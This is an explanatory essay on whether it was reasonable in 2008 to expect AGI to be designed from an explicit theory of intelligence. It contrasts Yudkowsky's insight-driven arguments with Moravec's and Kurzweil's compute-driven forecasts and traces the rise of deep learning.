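# Was It Reasonable in 2008 to Bet on AGI Designed from Principles?

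## The choice in 2008 and what happened afterwards

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Nobody in 2008 knew how to build one. A small group around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, hoped that someone would first work out a theory of how intelligence works and then design a system from it, so that its makers would understand why it worked. The term "principled AGI" here means such a system. Other people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the machine-learning researcher Shane Legg, had tied the arrival of general AI to the growth of computing power. Since 2008, progress has come mostly from large neural networks trained on fast hardware, and the people who build these networks only partly understand how they work.

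### The institute, the blog and the first AGI conference

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its motives were benevolent and stayed so while it rewrote itself. The "singularity" in the institute's name is the moment when self-improving machines far surpass human intelligence. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and from 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

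Little of the institute's early work was AI research in the ordinary sense. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded the institute, believed that for several years it had mainly explained the problems of AI safety to the public and to intellectuals, and that it turned to technical research only in 2013. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, Yudkowsky went largely quiet online to work on the research himself, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping to find and train others.

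He did much of this teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The blog was mainly about human judgment and its errors. An old description preserved in the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* lists psychology, economics and probability theory among its topics, and "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". AI got much more attention in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate there about whether a self-improving AI would gain power very suddenly, whether anyone needed a theory of Friendliness, and what to expect of whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. LessWrong, the community site that grew out of the blog in 2009, keeps an index of the debate, and the collected edition by Hanson and Yudkowsky is more than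 370 pages long.

The researchers who used the term AGI were also a small circle. They held their first international conference, AGI-08, in Memphis in March 2008. In the call for papers, which Williams (2007) circulated in *CFP*, the organisers said that AI researchers had set out to build machines with human-like general intelligence, found this very difficult, and fallen back on "narrow AI", programs for specific tasks. The organisers wanted to return to the original aim. AGI-08 accepted 49 papers, and the planners of AGI-09 limited attendance to 150.

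The organisers were particularly interested in projects that were based on "a coherent theory about 'intelligence' as a whole" and had an engineering plan and some concrete results. So Yudkowsky was not alone in wanting to start from a theory. Starting from a theory did not exclude neural networks, which the call lists among the welcome approaches. The programme committee included both Douglas Lenat, who had spent more than twenty years putting common-sense knowledge into a computer as logical rules, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading neural-network researcher.

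### Rules, networks and computing power

Lenat's project belonged to symbolic AI, also known as GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), in which people write the symbols and rules that a program reasons with. A medical program might have a rule that if an infection is bacterial and the patient is allergic to penicillin, the doctor should choose another antibiotic. It would chain hundreds of such rules together to reach a recommendation. A programmer can read the rules and trace how the program reached its answer. But somebody has to think of every rule, and nobody can say what the rules are for a task such as telling a cat from a dog in a photograph.

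A neural network contains no such rules. It consists of many simple connected units, each of which computes an output from a weighted average of its inputs. A network that reads handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The weights are random at first, so the answers are too. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that training runs the network on one example after another, each time strengthening the connections that push towards the right answer and weakening those that push towards a wrong one.

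The usual method for working out the adjustments is backpropagation. If L measures the network's error on an example and w is one of its weights, the derivative ∂L/∂w shows whether the error rises or falls as w grows, and how fast. The procedure calculates this derivative for the last layer, then uses the chain rule to work back layer by layer to the first. It then replaces each w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that keeps the steps short. After many repetitions the network may recognise digits well. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which a person cannot read as reasons. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

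All this takes a lot of arithmetic. "Compute" means the amount of calculation available to run or train an AI system, and engineers give a computer's speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). The compute needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples, so a network with a thousand times the weights and a hundred times the examples needs about a hundred thousand times the compute.

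By 2008, written rules had already lost a lot of ground in AI to methods that learn from data, but the learning methods in favour were mostly not neural networks. *What has surprised me in computer technology*, a retrospective by a New York University computer scientist, dates the triumph of learning from large bodies of data over symbolic reasoning to the 1990s and calls it decisive by 2000. The Understanding AI article describes an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 that left its writer with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Many researchers had moved to methods with more elegant mathematics, such as support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin.

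Principled AGI did not have to be symbolic AI either. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suggested that an AI might have to learn human values by observing people and asking them questions, because a fixed list of instructions would miss too much. Yudkowsky wanted the designers to understand the system, and a system that learns can meet that condition if they understand how and what it learns.

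The same 2010 paper briefly states the insight-driven view that AGI depends mainly on conceptual discoveries. It expresses the suspicion that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would not solve it. It adds that most of the AI field also saw software as the bottleneck, so the institute agreed with the majority on this point.

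On the compute-driven view, the growth of affordable computing power mainly determines when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky knew the family of ideas this view came from. In a post for MIRI (2007), he described a school he called "Accelerating Change", whose bolder members held that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves and can therefore be predicted.

If computers became a thousand times faster overnight and nobody had a new idea about intelligence, someone with the insight-driven view would think AGI hardly any closer. Someone with the compute-driven view would think it a good deal closer, because researchers could run experiments that had been out of reach, and those experiments would produce the missing ideas. Both sides can agree that AGI needs ideas as well as computers, but they disagree about which is scarce. The missing insight could be about how to train neural networks,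 so a person could hold the insight-driven view without expecting principled AGI.

### Three things the bet can mean

Yudkowsky and the institute's "bet on principled AGI" can refer to a forecast, a choice about where to put research effort, or a claim about safety. Each needs separate treatment because a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

The forecast is that the first AGI will come from an explicit theory of intelligence. How good a forecast it was depends on the probability attached to it and the evidence available at the time. The institute's published position was looser than a flat prediction. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody could have much confidence in human-level AI arriving within the next few decades, and they counted faster hardware and enormous datasets among the advantages that earlier researchers had lacked. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic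 Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) also considered the opposite possibility, that researchers would produce AI by accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding how the whole thing worked. He thought people might take this approach, and he presented it as leading to catastrophe.

Spending money and working years on principled AGI does not require believing that it is the most likely route. If a project has one chance in twenty of success, and success would be worth a hundred times what the project costs, the expected return is five times the cost. The decision also depends on what the same people could have done instead and how many others are already working on the alternatives. The institute's main line of research in 2010 was Friendly AI, and it wanted theoretical computer scientists to study systems that rewrite themselves while their goals stay fixed. One starting point was Schmidhuber's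 Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. But the 2010 paper also proposed research on brain emulation, models of AI risk and better institutions, and said that the institute was too small to do all of it.

The claim about safety is that people can make AGI safe only if they build it from principles they understand. Yudkowsky's argument starts from the observation that although nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do, engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they stick to designs they understand. The claim does not imply that AGI built this way will arrive first. Someone who accepts it could have expected neural networks to produce AGI first and still worked on principled AGI, because the neural network approach looked dangerous.

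The success of deep learning counts directly against the forecast, but it counts against the research decision only if people could already see in 2008 that the odds were too poor to justify the effort. It leaves the safety claim mostly unaffected, since deep learning produces what Yudkowsky warned about, powerful systems that their makers do not understand.

### From 2012 to 2026

The turning point was a contest in image recognition. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a new professor at Princeton, began assembling ImageNet, a collection that grew to 14 million labelled pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Understanding AI recounts that a mentor told her she was taking the idea too far. She later set up a yearly competition on a subset of 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and support vector machines won it in 2010 and 2011 with small improvements. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey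 Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, which they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. The right label was among its five best guesses for 85 percent of the pictures, ten percentage points more than for the 2011 winner. The design differed little from the networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read cheques, but it had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in a LeCun network of 1998. The result mostly supports the compute-driven view, but the faster chips would have been of little use here without Li's pictures, and a forecast based on computing power alone doesn't account for data.

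Progress in language followed after researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. This neural network design processes all the words of a passage in parallel and learns which words bear on which others. Large language models came from training transformers on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's GPT-2 appeared in 2019. In *2019 News*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen described that year's theme as scaling, meaning that larger models, more data and more compute kept giving better results. ChatGPT brought language models to the general public at the end of 2022. As of December 2026, the most capable general-purpose AI systems are still large neural networks from this line, and no system designed from an explicit theory of intelligence comes near them in capability. Yudkowsky has kept to the safety claim, and by 2023 he was publicly arguing for a halt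 to the development of advanced AI, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Gwern had followed AI closely through these years but had not taken neural networks seriously as a path to AGI. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for the same 2019 review, Gwern observed that events had gone much as Moravec, Schmidhuber and a few others predicted, and asked what everyone else should have made of such predictions beforehand: "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?" The evidence may have already favoured neural networks and people failed to weigh it properly, or they may have weighed it well enough and something happened that really was unlikely given what anyone knew.

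## The case for designing AGI from principles

Whether Yudkowsky was wrong or unlucky depends on what he claimed. Between 2002 and 2008 he wrote a long paper and many blog posts about how people could and could not build AGI. He had several reasons for wanting to design it from principles, and the success of deep learning has weakened some of them much more than others.

### Intelligence as a system of many parts

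Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described human intelligence as a "supersystem" of parts that do different jobs and depend on one another. He compared the parts to organs, since an animal that loses its heart dies rather than just slowing down. An AGI would need the right parts too, and he divided the design into five levels, from lowest to highest: computer code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

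Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple principle behind intelligence, as physicists had found a few equations behind many phenomena. A researcher would pick one feature of the brain, such as its parallel processing, build a program with that feature and expect the rest of intelligence to follow. Early promoters of neural networks had advertised them as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain. Yudkowsky thought a comparison to an earthworm's brain would have been fairer, though still too generous. He thought physics envy also discouraged researchers from building on one another's work. Lenat's program EURISKO, which could modify its own rules of thumb, had produced remarkable results, yet Lenat himself apparently never reused its design, and hardly anyone else did.

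In the paper, Yudkowsky credited neural networks with being "generically" intelligent, because people could train them on any problem where small adjustments lead towards better answers, within the limits of the available computing power. If so, faster computers should let networks solve harder problems. He didn't pursue this implication, and he wrote that such standalone methods were no substitute for a complete system.

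This argument has fared the worst of all Yudkowsky's arguments. Engineers have applied one training method to large, fairly uniform networks and obtained systems that converse, write programs and prove theorems, without having to design separate levels for concepts and deliberation. The trained networks may well contain plenty of specialised machinery, as a defender could argue, but Yudkowsky was writing about the complexity that designers would have to put in.

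His expectation came partly from a theory of the brain. He relied on the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who thought natural selection did not particularly tend to build organisms on simple, general principles. A later essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, contrasts the belief in many evolved modules with the view that the brain is mostly a general-purpose learner, and notes that the two lead to very different predictions about how AGI is likely to be reached. Someone who held the second view in 2002 would have had less reason to think neural networks were missing most of the design.

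### The missing insight

In 2007 Yudkowsky put the case differently, in a parable called *Artificial Addition*. It describes a world where people can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators contain tables of sums that experts have typed in, and the tables stop at a hundred. Everybody has a plan for a better calculator. Some want to type in more sums, or have the machine pick up arithmetic by reading the Web. Some want to evolve an adding program. Others want to train a neural network without worrying about how it adds, or are waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, which they expect on 27 April 2031, based on Moore's Law. None of them is looking for the rule that every schoolchild in our world learns, which is to add column by column and carry. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were likewise inventing ways around a gap in their knowledge when they should have been trying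 to fill it.

His real example of an insight that filled such a gap was the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a burglar alarm rings. You conclude that there was probably a burglar, but then you hear about a small earthquake nearby that could have set it off, and you conclude that there probably wasn't. Ordinary logic can't handle this, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers spent years patching it with special rules for exceptions. Pearl instead used a graph, now known as a Bayesian network, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability attached to each connection.

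Suppose, for example, that a burglary and an earthquake each have probability 0.001 on a given night, independently of each other, and that an alarm rings if and only if at least one of them happens. The probability that it rings is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.001/0.002, or about one half. If you then learn that there was an earthquake, that fully explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglary falls back to 0.001. If instead the police have told you that they caught a burglar, news of an earthquake makes no difference. The same few rules cover all of these cases, so nobody has to write an exception for each.

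Plenty of people in AI agreed that a lack of ideas was holding the field back. John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, wrote in an introduction for general readers that he thought computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier, if only people had known how to program them. He added that most researchers thought AI needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would reach the human level. McCarthy spent his career on symbolic AI, which Yudkowsky rejected, so this view was not tied to one school.

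The weak point of the parable is that addition has a short rule, and Yudkowsky assumed that intelligence does too. When he returned to the theme in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Robin Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them requires learning those details. Hanson also asked how often powerful insights occur and how many AGI would take, and found the record so far discouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. The distinction is fair, but a forecaster needs to answer both questions.

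Later events also counted against his list of foolish plans. Large language models, which are opaque networks trained on Web text with enormous computing power, combine three or four of the proposals he ridiculed. These networks can even add, although nobody programmed the carrying rule into them. Their makers needed new ideas, such as the transformer, but these were about how to train networks and didn't explain intelligence the way the carrying rule explains addition.

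### Copying what nobody understands

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky posted on 7 December 2008, contains his most direct argument against building AI without a theory. He compares it to building a flying machine when all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. Until you understand lift, and can see how a machine could fly without being much like a bird, you can only copy features such as feathers and hope the machine flies.

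He listed five popular plans of this kind: buying a supercomputer that performs as many operations per second as the brain and running the best available neural networks on it, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the Internet, typing in a vast number of common-sense facts (as Lenat was doing), duplicating a human brain part by part, and evolving an AI by simulated natural selection. He granted that brain duplication and simulated evolution would eventually work, although evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon, but he did not say the same of running neural networks on a supercomputer.

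Deep learning has more in common with the evolutionary plan than that list suggests. In both, nobody designs the solution, and a procedure makes many small changes that gradually improve performance. The big difference is how much computation they need. Evolution tries changes blindly, so one trial of one change shows only whether that change helped. Backpropagation calculates which way to move all the weights at once, using about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Yudkowsky knew this. Three weeks earlier he had explained backpropagation to his readers and warned them how much computing power it takes to improve a network by random changes. He accepted that blind search would reach general intelligence given an absurd amount of computation, and he knew of a far more efficient kind of search, but he didn't conclude that the more efficient kind might get there on computers people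 could afford.

Yudkowsky's argument also treats two kinds of ignorance as one. The researchers who trained networks understood why training reduces error, but not the networks it produced. Yudkowsky was right that it's hopeless to copy the look of a thing. His best example of successful copying was a robot that learned to run in about a minute, controlled by some twenty artificial neurons, and its builders had studied the biology closely enough to give every neuron its own equation. But AlexNet's makers succeeded without copying the look of anything, because they had an objective they could measure and a method that reliably improved performance on it. In *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader similarly objected that machine learning was already producing algorithms that people didn't understand and that beat the alternatives.

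### What the failure of symbolic AI proved

Yudkowsky criticized symbolic AI in his posts of November 2008, although he is sometimes taken for a defender of it. The textbook symbolic program contains the statements that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, and deduces that Socrates is mortal. On 15 November Yudkowsky pointed out that the computer does little of the thinking here. A person has already picked Socrates out of the scene, found "human" a useful category, decided that Socrates belongs in it and typed in the result. Afterwards a person reads the answer and acts on it by knocking the hemlock out of Socrates's hand.

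He thought logic was the right tool for checking a computer chip's design, where each transistor is reliably on or off and a chain of a million deductions can hold. Everyday categories are less clear-cut. If each step in a chain is right 999 times in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of making no errors is about 99 percent after ten steps and practically zero after a million. He did not expect symbolic AI to produce general intelligence, however large the computer.

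Many people concluded that neural networks must be the answer, which Yudkowsky thought was a plain mistake. In *Selling Nonapples* (2008), he imagined a wagon-builder whose wooden wagons keep catching fire and who announces that he will now build them from "nonwood". The builder has ruled out one material but still doesn't know which of the thousands of others to use.

The engineer Yudkowsky had in mind was Rodney Brooks, who built robots from many small reflexes, with no central plan or model of the world. When a robot's leg hits an obstacle, it lifts higher, but no part of the robot represents the obstacle. Yudkowsky thought Brooks had mainly taken things away, which left the programmers to restore order by hand. He preferred the work of Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won a 2005 race for driverless cars across 212 kilometres of desert. Thrun had also created a programming language that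 handled probabilities directly and let programmers leave gaps in their code. The computer filled the gaps from examples by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks. Thrun programmed a mail-delivery robot with 137 lines of code and less than two hours of training.

The comparison was less well supported than the moral. A commenter who signed as Shane, very probably Shane Legg, had asked the leader of a champion robot-football team about Brooks's approach, who said that it worked very well and that all the top teams used it. Yudkowsky replied that he would treat his view as unstable until he had more evidence.

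The moral holds up with one correction, which is that the failure of one approach does count a little in favour of each alternative. Suppose somebody in 2008 gave symbolic AI a 50 percent chance of being the route to AGI, neural networks 10 percent and everything else 40 percent. If symbolic AI is ruled out, neural networks rise to 10/50, or 20 percent, and everything else rises to 80 percent. Yudkowsky therefore went too far when he denied that a thousand failed programs were even suggestive evidence against symbolic AI. But 20 percent is still far below the confidence of people who believed in neural networks only because logic hadn't worked. The case for neural networks had to come from their own results, which arrived from 2012 onward.

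### Seventeen years to backpropagation

On 17 November Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks themselves, and he thought better of their mathematics than of their publicity. He likened neural networks to Newton and symbolic syllogisms to Aristotle. He also thought a neural network was easier to analyse than a typical symbolic program, because more of the important processing happens inside the computer, where a researcher can examine it.

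Most of the post is about how long the mathematics took. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and a constant, and output yes if the total was above zero. It could not learn the rule "one or the other but not both". Suppose there are two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights a and b and a constant c. The rule requires no for (0,0), so c ≤ 0. It requires yes for (1,0) and (0,1), so a + c > 0 and b + c > 0. Adding these gives a + b + 2c > 0, so a + b + c > −c ≥ 0. The machine therefore outputs yes for (1,1), where the right answer is no.

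Extra layers don't help if each one computes a linear function of the layer before, because a chain of linear functions is itself linear. Nonlinear layers would help, but nobody knew how to adjust their weights until backpropagation, which Yudkowsky dated to 1974, seventeen years after the Perceptron. He wrote that it looks obvious to anyone who knows calculus, and that he would have guessed it took three days at most if he hadn't known the history. He concluded that if such a simple step took seventeen years, people who thought AI was thirty years away should not put off work on the theory of Friendliness.

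The story also supports the insight-driven view, since one missing idea had held up a whole field. His readers argued about how far this goes. One compared AI to file-sharing, saying that fast Internet connections already existed and it took a single programmer with the right algorithm to make proper use of them. Another replied that file-transfer programs went back to the 1970s, and that Napster and BitTorrent became famous because they arrived just as connections were getting fast enough to make them useful.

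The history of neural networks fits the reply better. Backpropagation took seventeen years to arrive, and then another thirty-eight passed between 1974 and AlexNet. For most of that time, researchers had the central idea but lacked the data and computing power to show what it could do. Hardware does not explain the whole delay, because people also kept improving the methods. But anyone who cites the wait for backpropagation as evidence that insights are scarce also has to consider the longer delay that followed.

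### Probability theory as the standard

Behind the separate arguments was a conviction that intelligence follows laws, whether or not its builders know them. The law Yudkowsky cared about most was Bayes's rule. If H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence, the rule in its simplest form is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, the odds that a fair coin landed heads start at 1 to 1. Evidence that is four times as probable if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails raises those odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

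Hanson remarked in their debate that human babies plainly do without Bayes's rule. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the behaviour of shifting towards whatever makes the evidence more likely, not a formula written down in the system, and that no system could learn without some approximation to that behaviour. He saw such an approximation in Google's translation program, which translated Arabic well although its makers did not speak it. Peter Norvig of Google told him that the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it.

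This argument still holds after the success of deep learning. A language model gives a probability q(w) to each word w that might come next, and training penalises it by −log q(w) for the word that does come. If p(w) is the true frequency of each word, the average penalty is −Σ p(w) log q(w), which is lowest when q equals p for every word. So training pushes the network towards the correct probabilities. But the engineers only had to choose the penalty, not work out the reasoning the network uses to keep it low. Probability theory can therefore be the right standard for every intelligent system without giving any advantage to people who start from it.

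Yudkowsky's view of how much knowledge an AI needs built in was closer than Hanson's to how language models came about. Hanson expected AI to need a huge stock of shared, carefully prepared knowledge, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into a mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky pictured an AI rather like a growing child, but with even less information built in at the start. He wrote a few days later that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, not about already knowing them.

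He also held that a well-designed mind should achieve more than a human while using less sensory data and fewer computing operations. Today's models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they are poor examples of such a mind. Nobody has built a good example, so the claim remains untested.

### Trusting a system nobody understands

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* opens with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that this ignorance is a fact about people, so it can't be what makes the networks work. He adds that even someone who managed to build an AI without understanding how it works would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good.

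He hoped for an AI that would rewrite itself perhaps a billion times in succession and keep its goals throughout. If each rewrite independently has a chance ε of damaging the goals, the chance that they survive n rewrites is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a billion rewrites and ε at one in a billion, that is about 37 percent. No feasible amount of testing could show that ε was far below one in a billion, so he looked for something like a mathematical proof, which requires a design that people understand.

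People trust many things they don't understand, including other people and many medicines, because they have experience with them and the harm is limited if they are wrong. Yudkowsky was worried about a system that becomes much more powerful than anything its makers have experience with, and the success of deep learning doesn't resolve that concern. Partial understanding of a network might be enough to catch some dangers, even if it falls far short of proof.

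He still thinks people could understand intelligence if they had the time. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, points out that scientists who declared a phenomenon beyond understanding have usually been proved wrong. His belief is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that people would understand intelligence before they built AGI.

### What Yudkowsky predicted

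In 2023 Yarrow Bouchard asked on LessWrong when Yudkowsky had changed his mind about neural networks. Bouchard described him as strongly critical of them in 2008, citing Yudkowsky's remark that they had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years. Bouchard also remembered a Facebook discussion from the mid-2010s in which Yudkowsky doubted that deep learning was the direct route to AGI, and recalled more vaguely that he leaned towards symbolic AI.

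Gwern replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks can work. On Gwern's reading, Yudkowsky mainly objected that they were black boxes, which would be terribly hard to make safe, and he was wrong about timing. Gwern had made the same mistake, as had nearly everyone else who looked at neural networks then, because the results were so unimpressive.

The passage Bouchard quoted is weak evidence. In it, Yudkowsky explains that by "failing" he means "not yet succeeding", and says he draws no particular conclusion from this. He was annoyed with people who still presented a thirty-year-old idea as a revolution. The vague memory about symbolic AI also conflicts with everything he wrote about symbolic AI in 2008.

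But Gwern's version is too kind. If opacity had been Yudkowsky's main objection, he probably wouldn't have written in November that neural networks were easier to analyse than symbolic programs. In December he complained about opacity, but he gave as much prominence to his doubt that the networks would succeed at all. He left the brain-sized supercomputer with neural networks off his short list of plans that would eventually work. In *Artificial Addition* he had been blunter about clever ways around ignorance: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." Taken literally, that rules out what happened. In his defence, the supercomputer plan mentions only the most advanced networks available, and transformers did not exist in 2008. This is technically correct, but it doesn't fit the tone of the post, which would not have led readers to expect somewhat better networks on much bigger computers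 to work.

None of this was a forecast that principled AGI would come first. On 11 December 2008 Yudkowsky listed his positions for Hanson without arguing for them. He wrote that the "default case" was an unfriendly AI built by researchers with "shallow insights", who would lose control of it as it improved itself. Friendly AI built with deep insight was the "desired case". He therefore expected that, without a special effort, people who only half understood what they were doing would get there first, which describes deep learning fairly well. He was further off about the setting. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he said that he and his colleagues tended to picture a small team in a basement using new deep insights to build an AI that could reprogram itself. They did not picture companies spending billions of dollars on computers.

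His clearest error was to underestimate how far trained networks could go before anyone understood them, and he has since conceded that GPT-4 went further than he expected. It is harder to judge how serious the error was, because he attached no probability to any of these statements. Someone could have written nearly all of these posts while giving brain-scale neural networks either a one-in-five or a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching AGI by 2030. One LessWrong commenter complained that leaving out probabilities let his defenders reinterpret the posts later, and the dispute between Bouchard and Gwern lends some support to that complaint.

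## Moravec and Kurzweil on computing power

Hans Moravec compared AI with flight more than thirty years before Yudkowsky did, and drew nearly the opposite lesson. Yudkowsky thought people had to understand lift before they could build a flying machine that wasn't a copy of a bird. Moravec thought the early inventors' main problem had been weak engines. He wrote in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that engineers make the best progress on aerodynamics once they have some mediocre aeroplanes to experiment with. He respected the attempt to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles, but considered it slow.

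### A million times too slow

Moravec was then a doctoral student at Stanford, working on a robot cart with a camera. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that year, the cart moved a metre at a time, stopping for ten to fifteen minutes before each move while a computer processed its pictures. Moravec suspected that the computer was far too slow and tried to work out by how much.

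The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated human vision as a stream of million-point pictures, ten a second. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he estimated that the brain performs about a thousand simple operations on each picture, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations per second. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one, so it was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow. Moravec reduced this figure by a factor of about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He still estimated that the PDP-10 was about a million times too slow to match the whole brain.

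He argued that this gap had distorted the whole field. Most problems in AI had brute-force solutions that needed more computing power than anyone had, so researchers spent years looking for efficient solutions that might not exist. With faster machines, they could try the crude methods, compare them and improve the best. Rich Sutton made much of the same argument in 2019, calling it "the bitter lesson".

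Moravec also thought electronics could close the gap within a decade. A million PDP-10s would run roughly 10¹² instructions per second, and ASCI Red became the first supercomputer to reach that speed at the end of 1996. So his first hardware forecast was about ten years too early.

John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral supervisor, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful, a thousand times the power Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers might be enough with good enough programs. According to Huxiu, this disagreement was the main reason Moravec wrote for the public.

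### From the retina to the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and explained his reasoning. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job.

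The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or some movement in one small patch of the scene, and it does this about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina's work takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much work for its size, the whole brain is worth 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS, which is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

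The multiplication by 100,000 is the doubtful step. Moravec scaled by volume. Scaling by his own neuron counts, about 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives a factor of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10¹² instructions per second for the brain. He also did not show that tissue used for planning or language does the same amount of computing per cubic centimetre as tissue that detects edges. His figure of 10¹⁴ was for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, and he said it was probably too low for simulating the neurons individually.

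Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible, so the chess result is compatible with his estimate but hardly confirms it.

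When computing power doubles every eighteen months, an estimate of the brain's power that is wrong by a factor of 100 moves Moravec's forecast by only about ten years. The assumed rate of growth matters as much. He estimated that AI programs in 1998 had 500 MIPS, so they needed 200,000 times more to match the brain, or between 17 and 18 doublings. With a doubling every year, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, they would get there around 2016. Eighteen months per doubling gives 2024, and two years gives 2033. He predicted that machines with the power of a brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

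### Thirty years at one MIPS

By 1998, AI researchers had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s and had little to show for it, which was a reason to doubt this forecast. Moravec replied that for most of that time they had been using computers with the power of an insect's brain. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

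The computing power available to each AI program barely rose before about 1990 because researchers were working on less and less expensive machines. Moravec (1998) recounted in *Power and Presence* that American defence funding gave AI laboratories the use of $10 million machines in the mid-1960s. They had to manage with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. There were more research groups, each with a cheaper computer, and this used up nearly all the gain from falling prices. Around 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, and the power available to each program began to rise. By 1998, programs could read printed text and recognise speech, and robots had driven across the country.

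If Moravec is right about the freeze, the failures of those years are very weak evidence about whether AGI needs new ideas or faster computers, because a program with an insect's computing power would probably have failed either way. His argument therefore removes an objection to the compute-driven view, but it isn't evidence for that view.

The evidence had to come from fields where computing power did grow. Chess was the best of these, because its prestige attracted large computer companies. Chess programs improved from beginner level in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997 with what Moravec called a "handful of good ideas" and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because programmers knew early on that they could turn computing power into better moves by searching further ahead. Nobody in 1998 knew of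 a comparable method for holding a conversation.

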